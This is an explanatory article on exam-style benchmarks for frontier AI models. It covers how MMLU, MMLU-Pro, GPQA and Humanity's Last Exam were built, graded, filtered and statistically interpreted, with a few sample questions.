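# Exam-style benchmarks for frontier AI models: from graduate-level tests to Humanity's Last Exam, and what they measure

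## What an exam-style benchmark is and how its scores are produced

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of questions with short, known answers. Researchers give the questions to an AI model and report the share it gets right. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As in a university or professional exam, some questions are multiple-choice and others require a number, a name or a formula. The best-known benchmarks include MMLU (2020), which covers a broad range of academic subjects; GPQA (2023), with graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry; FrontierMath (2024), a set of very hard mathematics problems; and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2025), which spans more than a hundred subjects.

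In an agentic test, by contrast, a model uses tools to carry out a long task, and the tester checks the result. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs dozens of agentic tests and exams. In one agentic test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gives a model up to 500 steps at a computer terminal and counts a task as passed only if every check on the finished work succeeds.

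Exams are cheap to run because a program can mark them, and the same questions can go to any number of models. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating marking pushes evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score, which may not be the abilities they care about.

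An item is one question together with its answer key, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct even if it is wrong.

### From prompt to mark

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question about hummingbirds, which have a small oval bone embedded near the muscle that lowers the tail. The question is how many paired tendons this bone supports, and it ends with "Answer with a number."

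The tester's software sends this text to the model with a standing instruction, called the system prompt, to give an explanation, then the answer, then a confidence between 0% and 100%. The confidence is used to calculate a separate measure, calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A current frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, usually reasons at length before answering, but the reasoning earns no marks. A model that reaches the right number by a bad argument therefore scores the same as one that uses the correct bird anatomy. Phan and colleagues encouraged question writers who saw this happen to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices.

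The software then finds the final answer in the response and compares it with the key, using a method that depends on the type of question.

For multiple-choice questions, the grading software compares the model's letter with the correct one. Artificial Analysis instructs the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A" and uses a pattern-matching rule to extract the letter. If that rule finds nothing, the software tries a series of looser ones, for phrasings like "answer is B" or a lone letter at the end. It takes the last match, since a model may correct itself partway through. These rules can greatly affect the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, found that the older model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA with four options per question, where blind guessing would earn 25%. The model had failed to put its answers in the required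 form, so Epoch's strict rule gave them no credit. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses a language model to read the response when pattern matching fails on a malformed answer.

An older method avoids having to extract an answer from the model's writing. The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its answer. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on testing methods, traces this practice to early-stage models that could not reliably answer in a clean format, and dates the standard use of written answers for finished models to about 2024. Written answers are closer to how people use the models, but a model may not give its answer in the expected format.

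When the answer is a number or a short string, a script can check for an exact match. For the AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, Artificial Analysis used a script that standardized the mathematical notation before comparing answers with the key, with a language model as a backup. Most exact-match questions in HLE are harder to score with a script. A literal comparison marks "six" wrong if the answer key has "6", and a formula can be written in infinitely many equivalent ways.

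### Judge models

Testers grade such answers with a judge model, a language model that decides whether a free-form answer matches the key. In HLE, the judge receives the question, the full response and the key. It extracts the final answer, explains whether any difference from the key is meaningful, and returns yes or no. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key. They allow "a small margin of error for numerical problems" but don't specify the size of that margin.

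Phan and colleagues give an example of a judge accepting an answer written differently from the key. The key was cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))), and the model had written cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The judge applied a half-angle identity, found the two expressions equal and marked the answer correct. The prompt that Artificial Analysis used for the AIME is stricter. It permits only trivial simplifications, and in one of its worked examples 3245/5 does not count as a match for 649, although the two are equal. Whether an equivalent answer is marked correct can therefore depend on the judge's instructions.

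Language models used as graders have known biases towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own model family. But an exam judge is given the official answer, which seems to remove most of the problem. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared judges of different families and levels of reasoning effort on exam questions. When the judges had the official answer and any published marking criteria, the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the official answer, reliability fell sharply and scores rose. Similarly, scores on *JFinBench* hardly changed when a Claude model re-graded answers that a GPT model had graded.

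Scale Labs, which built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with the Center for AI Safety, warns on its leaderboard for the exam that different judges and prompts can produce small differences in edge cases, such as how much precision an answer needs. It asks testers to document the judge and prompt they use. Scale Labs uses o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, as its judge. Artificial Analysis replaced its HLE judge, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, after checking candidates against human judgement. Even a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will mark a right answer wrong if the answer key is wrong.

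### Pass@1 and the test conditions

The headline score is usually pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly when each answer counts as a single attempt. The model may still answer each question several times. In a typical case, described on Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the company puts each of the 198 questions to a model five times, marks all 990 answers separately and divides the number correct by 990. A question answered correctly on three of the five attempts therefore earns three-fifths of a mark. Pass@k is more generous because it credits a question if any one of k attempts succeeds, so a reader who mistakes a pass@k score for pass@1 will overrate the model.

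A pass@1 score means little without its test conditions, which include the wording of the prompt, any tools such as web search or the ability to run code, and the amount of reasoning allowed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to record the exact model version, the company serving it, the number of attempts per item and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The conditions also include the judge model, if the exam uses one, and the set of questions. For instance, Artificial Analysis ran HLE on its 2,158 text-only questions, while the Scale Labs leaderboard covers all 2,500.

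Some of these settings matter much more than others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be chance on a test of 198 questions. The choice of company serving the model made a larger difference. Some providers cut responses short or returned nothing, and Epoch counted these failures as wrong answers in this experiment. One provider never received the setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high effort all produced the same performance.

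Discrepancies between published scores cannot always be traced to a cause. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature. This case may be unusual, since Epoch also found that developers' scores on this exam generally match independent runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement in which it invited comments until the end of March 2026 on its draft guide to such testing.

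### The margin of error

Even under identical conditions a score depends on which questions happened to make it into the exam. Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, proposed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to treat the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions that nobody has written down. The exam then works like an opinion poll, and the poll's arithmetic applies. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the 95% margin of error is

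1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The square root is the standard error, which is how much the score would typically shift if the exam's writers had drawn a different set of n questions. A band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the center covers 95% of a bell curve.

If a model scores 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, p(1 − p) is 0.09. Dividing by 198 gives 0.00045, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.0213. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.2 points either way, so the score is compatible with anything from roughly 86% to 94%. For a score of 46% on the 2,500 questions of HLE, the same steps give 0.2484 / 2,500, a standard error of just under 0.01 and a margin of about 2 points. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists a nearly identical result for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, 46.12 plus or minus 1.95. The formula fails at the extremes. For example, it gives a perfect score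 a margin of zero, which isn't credible on a test of 198 questions.

Repeated attempts at each question narrow the margin of error, but only up to a limit. Five answers to one question are not five independent questions, so putting 990 into the formula in place of 198 would wrongly shrink the margin from 4.2 points to 1.9. The right method is to average the attempts on each question, then compute the standard error across questions. Miller worked out the gain for an exam whose questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. Four attempts per question halve the variance, which narrows the margin by about 30%, and no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it.

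Whether the margin should include that part depends on what the score is for. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, from February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions like them. The simple formula suits generalized accuracy. It gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency. Most people who quote a score want to draw a conclusion about a subject such as graduate-level science, not about 198 particular questions, so the wider margin is usually appropriate.

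Scale Labs counts one model as significantly better than another only if their intervals do not overlap, which requires a gap of about 3.9 points near 46% on HLE. This rule is stricter than necessary, because the margin on the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here about 2.8 points. The scores also aren't independent, since both models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to about 2 points. These margins account only for chance in which questions were drawn, not for wrong answer keys or mismatched test conditions.

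### The correction for guessing

On multiple-choice exams part of any score may be luck of a simpler kind. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share c of the items and picks blindly among k options on the rest. Its expected score is p = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives the correction for guessing:

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 39% on four-option questions becomes (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 19%. The model could answer only about half as many questions without guessing as its raw score implied. With ten options, 39% becomes 32%. The correction is small for high scores, so 90% on four-option questions becomes 87%.

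The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, so the correction overstates how many answers it knows. The corrected score can also be negative, as it is for Yi-34B-Chat, whose raw score is 15%. This strongly suggests that something other than ignorance is lowering the score. Published scores are normally uncorrected. HLE needs the correction much less than GPQA does because only about a quarter of its questions are multiple choice. Those questions have at least five options each, so blind guessing on them earns less than 5% overall.

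### Ceilings, leaks and validity

An exam is saturated when top models score so close to the highest attainable mark that the exam no longer separates them. That mark, called the noise ceiling, is the highest score a fully competent test-taker could expect. It is rarely 100%, because some items are wrong or ambiguous. If 10 out of 200 answer keys are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly gets 95%.

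Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or their answers, either in its training data or through a search during the test. It can raise a score without any gain in ability. The main precaution is a private set of questions, which the exam's makers keep unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it was probably exposed to the public ones or something close to them.

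Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An exam can have a flawless answer key, no leaks and a tiny margin of error and still lack construct validity if people treat its score as evidence of an ability its questions don't test. Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy on their exam, HLE, would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

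## MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA: how the graduate-level tests were written

Language models overtook the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year. They came close to the human score on GLUE's harder successor about a year after its release. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) argued that such tests missed most of what the models might know. The models had been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, while the popular common-sense benchmarks tested abilities that almost every child has. Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU to measure how much a model had learned from all that text.

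Earlier benchmarks usually came with a large set of practice questions for training the model. Hendrycks and colleagues skipped this training and gave the model at most five worked examples in the prompt. They reasoned that people don't learn law from practice tests. Fewer than 5,000 questions were available from the US bar exam, while a single legal encyclopedia ran to 164 volumes.

### MMLU: questions borrowed from human exams

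MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, so only part of it is graduate-level. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free sources online. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, as well as questions for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books.

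One question from the Professional Medicine subject describes a man whose blood calcium is low after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck. The test-taker must pick which damaged vessel explains the low calcium. Low calcium suggests a problem with the parathyroid glands, which sit behind the thyroid and regulate calcium. Their blood comes mainly from the inferior thyroid artery, a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, which is one of the four options. Answering requires knowing two facts of anatomy and physiology and making one short inference.

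The subjects vary widely in size because the students took whatever questions were freely available. When another team later merged the 57 subjects into 14 broader ones, law had 1,763 questions and engineering had 145. In a simple average over all questions, law counts about twelve times as much as engineering.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy on MMLU at 89.8%, which is often rounded to 90% and quoted as the human score. They used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind each subject, such as around 87% for the medical licensing exam, rather than giving MMLU to a group of experts. Where no such score existed, they made "an educated guess", and then they combined the numbers. The figure therefore estimates how a hypothetical panel with a top-5% candidate for each subject would score. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks,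 did take the test and scored 34.5%, or about 13% after the correction for guessing.

### MMLU-Pro: harder questions and more options

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and more than a year later most of the best models still scored 86% or 87%. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspected three causes: having only four answer options made shortcuts and lucky guesses too easy, most questions needed knowledge but little reasoning, and some questions had wrong or missing answers, which capped the attainable score.

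MMLU-Pro ran eight small models on MMLU and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly. This is a mild form of adversarial filtering, which keeps only questions that a chosen set of current models fails. It removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions (42%), including 60% of the business questions, 57% of history and 16% of mathematics. MMLU-Pro then added problems from a website of worked science and engineering exercises and from two existing collections of theorem-based and college-level science problems. The new engineering questions come almost entirely from the website. Both the removals and the additions shifted the exam towards calculation.

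GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote extra wrong options to bring most questions from four choices to ten. A generated "wrong" option can easily be right, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged suspicious ones and human experts reviewed them. They found 1,953 such options among the questions taken from MMLU alone. After the deletions, 83% of the 12,032 questions still had ten options, and the average was 9.47, so blind guessing would score roughly 11%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gained no advantage from having written the extra options.

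Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, fell from 88.7% to 72.6%. Having fewer lucky guesses explains very little of that drop, since correcting for guessing still leaves a fall from about 85% to 69%. Guessing explains more of the drop for a weak model such as Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, which fell by 27 points before the correction and by about 23 after it. MMLU-Pro also separated the top models better. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 2 points on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro.

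The best evidence that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning than MMLU is that GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo gained more on it from writing out their reasoning before choosing an option. Their scores rose by 19 and 15 points on MMLU-Pro, whereas on MMLU GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points and GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing. Knowledge still matters a lot. When experts reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to a lack of specialist knowledge.

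Wang and colleagues also tried 24 reasonable wordings of the prompt. Changing the wording typically moved a model's score by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, with a maximum of 11, and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, with a maximum of 3.7. This makes MMLU-Pro scores from different testers easier to compare. The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because the team changed the questions, the number of options and the error rate all at once.

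### GPQA: questions that non-experts cannot look up

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023 for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisors cannot check themselves. In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein said this problem first convinced him that existing evaluations were inadequate.

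In a scalable oversight experiment, a non-expert might work on a hard question with an AI model that has more knowledge of the subject but is often wrong. The non-expert decides which answer to accept, perhaps after questioning the model or following a debate between two models. The researcher then counts how often the accepted answer matches one that experts have confirmed. If the supervision method works, the person and the model together should do better than either alone.

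Such an experiment needs an unusual kind of question. If the non-expert could find the answer with a search engine, there would be nothing to supervise, and if experts disagreed about the answer, the researcher couldn't score the result. Rein and colleagues therefore wanted the widest possible gap between experts and everyone else. They hired 61 freelancers who had or were working towards a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry, and each question went through several hands:

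1. A writer composed a four-option question in their own field and explained the answer.
2. A second expert in the field answered it and gave feedback, and the writer could revise the question.
3. A third expert answered the revised version.
4. Three non-experts tried it. They were also highly trained, but in other fields, and they could use the whole web apart from AI assistants. They spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

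The pay averaged about $95 an hour, much of it in bonuses. Writers earned more when experts answered their question correctly and when non-experts got it wrong. This gave them a reason to avoid trick or ambiguous questions, which experts would miss, and easy ones, which non-experts would get right. The experts and non-experts who checked the questions also earned bonuses for correct answers, so the non-experts' poor results were probably not due to a lack of effort.

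One of the sample questions in the GPQA paper concerns a sperm from one species that someone injects into the egg of another. Both species have the same number of chromosomes, and the test-taker has to say what mainly kills the resulting zygote, or fertilized egg. The options, roughly, are that:

- proteins on the egg's coat cannot bind the foreign sperm
- genes from the two species interact badly
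- incompatible chromosomes make meiosis fail
- the chromosomes don't recombine

The injection carries the sperm past the egg's coat, which rules out the first option. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and recombination happens during it. Problems with either can make an animal sterile, but a zygote is far too early in development for meiosis. This leaves the harmful interaction between genes, which is the answer marked correct. A web search doesn't help much, because egg-coat proteins and failed meiosis do keep species apart in other circumstances. The searcher has to notice that the question says "injected", which rules out the egg coat, and "zygote", which rules out meiosis.

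Some researchers still use GPQA as Rein intended. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests ways for a less capable judge to settle disagreements between stronger "expert" models. Its 620 cases are questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a larger multiple-choice set on which the models naturally disagreed. As models improve, such disagreements become rarer, and GPQA becomes less useful both for this purpose and for ranking models.

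### How the Diamond set was chosen

GPQA comes in three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions. Almost everyone now reports scores on the smallest, Diamond. It is usually described as containing only questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

The best-known human scores for GPQA are 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports them for the set of 448, but many other sources report them for Diamond, including *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. They can't be right for Diamond. If both experts answered each question correctly, the experts' score would be 100%, and if at most one in three non-experts did, the non-experts' average would be at most 33%.

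Rein and colleagues reported that experts answered about 81% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly and non-experts 22%. Given the experts' score, some questions must have been included even though an expert got them wrong. The non-experts scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing, which seems odd for people with advanced degrees and half an hour of web access.

Most of this oddity comes from the selection. Suppose each non-expert had a 34% chance of getting any question right. All three would fail on 0.66³ of the questions, or 29%, and exactly one would succeed on 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or 44%. If we keep only those questions, the non-experts' average is (0.44 / 3) / 0.73, or 20%. So the rule alone could lower their score from 34% to about 20%, even if the Diamond questions were no harder than the rest. Selection also raises the experts' score, because the rule favors questions on which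 they happened to do well. New non-experts would probably score above 22% on Diamond, and new experts below 81%.

### What "above expert level" means

OpenAI ran something close to that second experiment. It recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model, that o1 was the first model to beat them. The announcement doesn't state how many people took part, how long they had, whether they could search the web or what they earned for a right answer. A later OpenAI article gave the "expert baseline" for GPQA as 70%, which matches none of the figures in the original paper and presumably comes from OpenAI's own test.

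o1's lead was narrow at first. It scored 77.3%, about 7 points above the humans' 70%, but with 198 questions the margin of error on its score was nearly 6 points. It scored below the original experts' 81%, although that number is inflated. The lead also depended heavily on physics, where o1 scored 93%, compared with 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. OpenAI published no matching breakdown for the humans. It cautioned that the result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

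As of late 2026, the best score that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is well above all three human baselines (65%, 70% and 81%), so whichever one is used, it is safe to conclude that the best models beat a typical PhD-holder on questions of this kind.

Whether models beat human expertise is less clear, because the baseline often measures individuals working outside their narrow specialty. A physicist who studies superconductors counts as an expert on a GPQA question about stars. The person who wrote each question presumably knew the answer, so a panel with the right specialist for each one could answer nearly every question that has a correct answer key, far more than the 65% that individual experts scored. The individual experts' score rises to 74% when clear mistakes that they recognized in retrospect are discounted.

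The definition of "expert level" also differs between exams. On MMLU it is an estimated score for the top 5% of exam candidates, while on GPQA it is the average score of paid validators. A model could therefore score above expert level on GPQA and below it on MMLU without being any worse at MMLU's subjects.

### Building a better human baseline

GPQA's human baseline is one of the better documented ones. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people perform on questions about images, audited 101 benchmark reports from that field and found that only 49 had a human baseline. Of those 49, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution, which can determine whether a person can see the relevant detail.

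*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. For a human baseline, the details developers should disclose include how many people were tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found "noticeable differences" between its criteria and the companies' disclosures. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, which predates the standard, would also have fallen short of it.

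*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, comes closer to meeting the standard. Its human baseline comes from experts who had no part in building the benchmark. Three-quarters of them held doctorates, and the researchers matched each person's specialty to the subfield of the questions, which partly solves the problem of the superconductor physicist. Like the models, the experts answered once unaided and again after receiving background knowledge for the task, and each time they explained their reasoning and stated their confidence.

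Such a careful baseline is expensive and may not stay useful for long. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists "expert human superiority" as a feature of older benchmarks and suggests that some new tests should drop it, for instance by posing problems that no human has solved. In *Position*, a paper on the aims of AI evaluation, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that measuring whether a model working alone can outperform people steers developers towards replacing them, and that evaluators should instead measure how well people and models do together. Rein and colleagues wrote GPQA for a fairly similar experiment.

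## Humanity's Last Exam: how it was written and revised

By the end of 2024 the best models had passed 90% on MMLU, and OpenAI's o1 had scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the PhD holders the company tested. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, wanted an exam that left more room for improvement. Dan Hendrycks, first author of the MMLU paper, was one of the project's senior supervisors.

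The two organizations and the people who wrote the questions describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), an article in *Nature*. They wanted to combine the breadth of MMLU with GPQA's practice of having specialists write and review the questions. GPQA had given up that breadth to concentrate on three sciences. They also hoped the scores would give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing AI progress and its risks.

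### Collecting questions that models fail

The makers crowdsourced the questions in autumn 2024. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

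Each question needed a short answer that experts in the field would accept and that a quick web search would not turn up. Writers could draw on their own unpublished research or on very specific knowledge, such as historical details and local customs. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Writers also had to provide a detailed solution, their name and their institution.

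Before a writer submitted a question, the collection website tested it on the frontier models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. This adversarial filtering was much stricter than MMLU-Pro's, which used small models and dropped only the questions that more than half of them could answer.

An exact-match question passed the filter only if every model answered it incorrectly. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, because it might have picked the right option by luck. If six models guess at random among five options, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.8⁶, or 26%, while the chance that no more than one is right is 66%. Without this allowance, the filter would have rejected about three-quarters of the five-option questions on which the models were only guessing.

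The *Nature* article also gives a second version of the multiple-choice rule, under which the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. For a text-only question with five options, the two versions agree. Both allow one correct answer out of six (17%, below the 20% expected from guessing) and reject two (33%). For a question with an image and five options, they conflict, because one correct answer out of four is 25%.

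The website logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Scale Labs calls the 70,000 "submissions" on its leaderboard page, but they were probably not all different questions, because writers could change a question that a model had answered correctly and try it again. The makers encouraged this when the model's reasoning had been faulty.

### Two rounds of review

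The 13,000 questions then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. Scale AI recruited the reviewers through Outlier, its platform for freelance experts, and trained them. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. Many of the writers were academics who had never written questions for an AI model. About 6,000 questions remained after this round. In the second round, the organizers and reviewers they had trained chose the final questions. They published most of these and kept others as a private set.

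The reviewers mostly checked whether a question followed the guidelines, not whether its answer was right. According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. This is a major difference from GPQA, where two other experts tried to answer every question. GPQA's writers also earned more when those experts agreed with them, whereas HLE's organizers gave the prizes to the questions they judged best.

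Light checking is risky after adversarial filtering because a wrong answer key helps a question pass the filter. A model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question looks hard. For example, suppose that 500 of 10,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and that the models fail to match the key on 95% of those but on only 15% of the other 9,500. The filter then keeps 475 questions with wrong keys and 1,425 with right ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 25%. These inputs are invented, but they imply that 19% of drafts pass, which is close to the real ratio of 13,000 to 70,000.

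The makers knew that some errors would get through, so they carried out two audits before release. In each, students from top US universities worked through a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student disputed an answer, the organizers, the auditors and the question's writer discussed it until they agreed. The first audit revealed common kinds of bad question, such as those that depended on rounded numbers or came from writers with few accepted questions. The makers removed or revised similar questions across the exam before drawing the second sample. Their final estimate is that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. Outside auditors have made their own estimates.

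Some answers are hard for anyone but the contributor to check. The makers included questions based on contributors' own experiments to test knowledge that is not readily available online, so a reviewer may find no published source that confirms or refutes the answer. In some multiple-choice questions, the task is to pick the most plausible option. The makers say that outside reviewers sometimes misjudged these by looking for a source that settled the question without reference to the options.

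### What the exam contains

Mathematics accounts for 41% of the 2,500 public questions, more than the next four categories together. Biology and medicine make up 11%, and computer science and AI 10%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a miscellaneous category each make up 9%, followed by chemistry with 7% and engineering with 4%. Because the score is a simple average, a 10-point improvement in mathematics alone raises a model's overall score by about 4 points, while the same improvement in chemistry raises it by 0.7.

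About three-quarters of the questions require an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice. Around 14% include an image needed to answer the question.

A sample question in the *Nature* article shows a Roman tombstone inscription and asks for a translation of the part in Palmyrene, the script of the ancient Syrian city of Palmyra. The question includes a transliteration, in which RGYN is the name Regina, the next words identify her as the freedwoman of a man called Barates, and HBL means "alas". Anyone who reads Palmyrene can answer with little further reasoning, but few people can read it. It is also hard to make an exam proof against searching. The tombstone, from South Shields in northern England, is well known, so a person who recognized it could look up the translation.

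A computer science question depends much more on reasoning. It describes a network of points, some joined by lines, which mathematicians call a graph. Two tokens sit at opposite ends of a line. At each step, one token, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbor of the other token's point. The test-taker must say for which of five classes of network every possible placement of the tokens becomes equally likely in the long run, wherever they start.

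Each move is as likely as its reverse, so the process favors no placement over another. The answer then depends on whether the tokens can reach every placement. They can't if the network is in separate pieces, because neither token can cross between pieces. They also can't if the network is bipartite, meaning that you can color its points black and white so that every line joins a black point to a white one. A token that starts on black must always land next to the other token, which is on white, so it stays on black. The answer is therefore the class of connected networks that are not bipartite. The option "all connected graphs" is wrong because it includes bipartite ones.

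This question requires no obscure facts, and a good mathematics student could solve it. The makers filtered for questions that the models of 2024 got wrong, and such questions are not always hard for people.

### What the filter did to the launch scores

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The exam's makers had used all four models to filter the questions, choosing them partly because these models failed them. They describe the low scores as "partially by design".

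No exact-match question could enter the exam if any of these models had answered it correctly, but the models still scored above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose that writers submit 1,000 questions, that a model has a 30% chance of solving each one on any attempt, and that this model is the only filter. It fails about 700 of them on the first attempt, and those 700 enter the exam. It still has a 30% chance of solving each of these questions on a new attempt, so when it takes the exam, it solves about 210 of them, or 30%.

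In this example the filter had no lasting effect, because all the questions were equally hard for the model. Real questions vary in difficulty, so suppose the model solves 500 of the questions 90% of the time and the other 500 only 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. The filter keeps about 50 of the easier questions and 450 of the harder ones. On a second attempt, the model solves about 45 from each group, which is 90 out of 500, or 18%. The model's ability is unchanged, but its score has fallen from 50% because most of the remaining questions are the harder ones.

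Using several models makes the filter stricter. If six models each solve a question 30% of the time, and their successes are independent, all six will fail it with a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%. But a writer who submitted the question ten times, with trivial changes of wording, would have a 71% chance of getting it past all six models at once on at least one attempt. The exam therefore probably includes some questions that the filter models could often solve.

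Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn up to 4.8% on the whole exam. Three of the four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) scored less than that, even with their answers to the other questions counted. The filter had favored multiple-choice questions with a wrong option that the models tended to pick.

For these reasons, small differences between scores near zero mean little, and the benchmark's makers warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress." Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-4o is larger than the margin of error, but both scores depend heavily on which questions the filter happened to remove. The filter also hides real differences in ability, because it removed questions that o1 could reliably solve and GPT-4o could not, which would have shown o1's full advantage.

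The exam was easier for models that were not used to filter its questions. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, slightly more than o1 scored on the full exam. But the makers had removed the questions that o1 answered in the filter and not those that only R1 could answer, so the scores don't show that R1 was as good as o1. Any new model has the same advantage over the filter models if it makes different mistakes from theirs. This advantage may explain some of the early rise in scores after launch, but it can hardly explain GPT-5's score of 25.3% in 2025.

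### The missing human baseline

Neither the preprint by Phan and colleagues nor the *Nature* article reports a human score for the exam, but the article describes "a marked gap" between the models and "the expert human frontier". That claim rests on each question's writer presumably knowing the answer. It therefore compares a single model with nearly 1,000 specialists, each answering only their own questions.

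No individual could come close to that standard. Someone who solved every mathematics question and nothing else would score 41%, and a mathematician would probably fail most questions outside their specialty. To obtain a human baseline like GPQA's, researchers would have to recruit experts in more than a hundred subjects and pay them to work on problems that might take hours. Students in the makers' two audits solved samples of the exam, but the makers used their work to check the answer keys and published a disagreement rate instead of a score.

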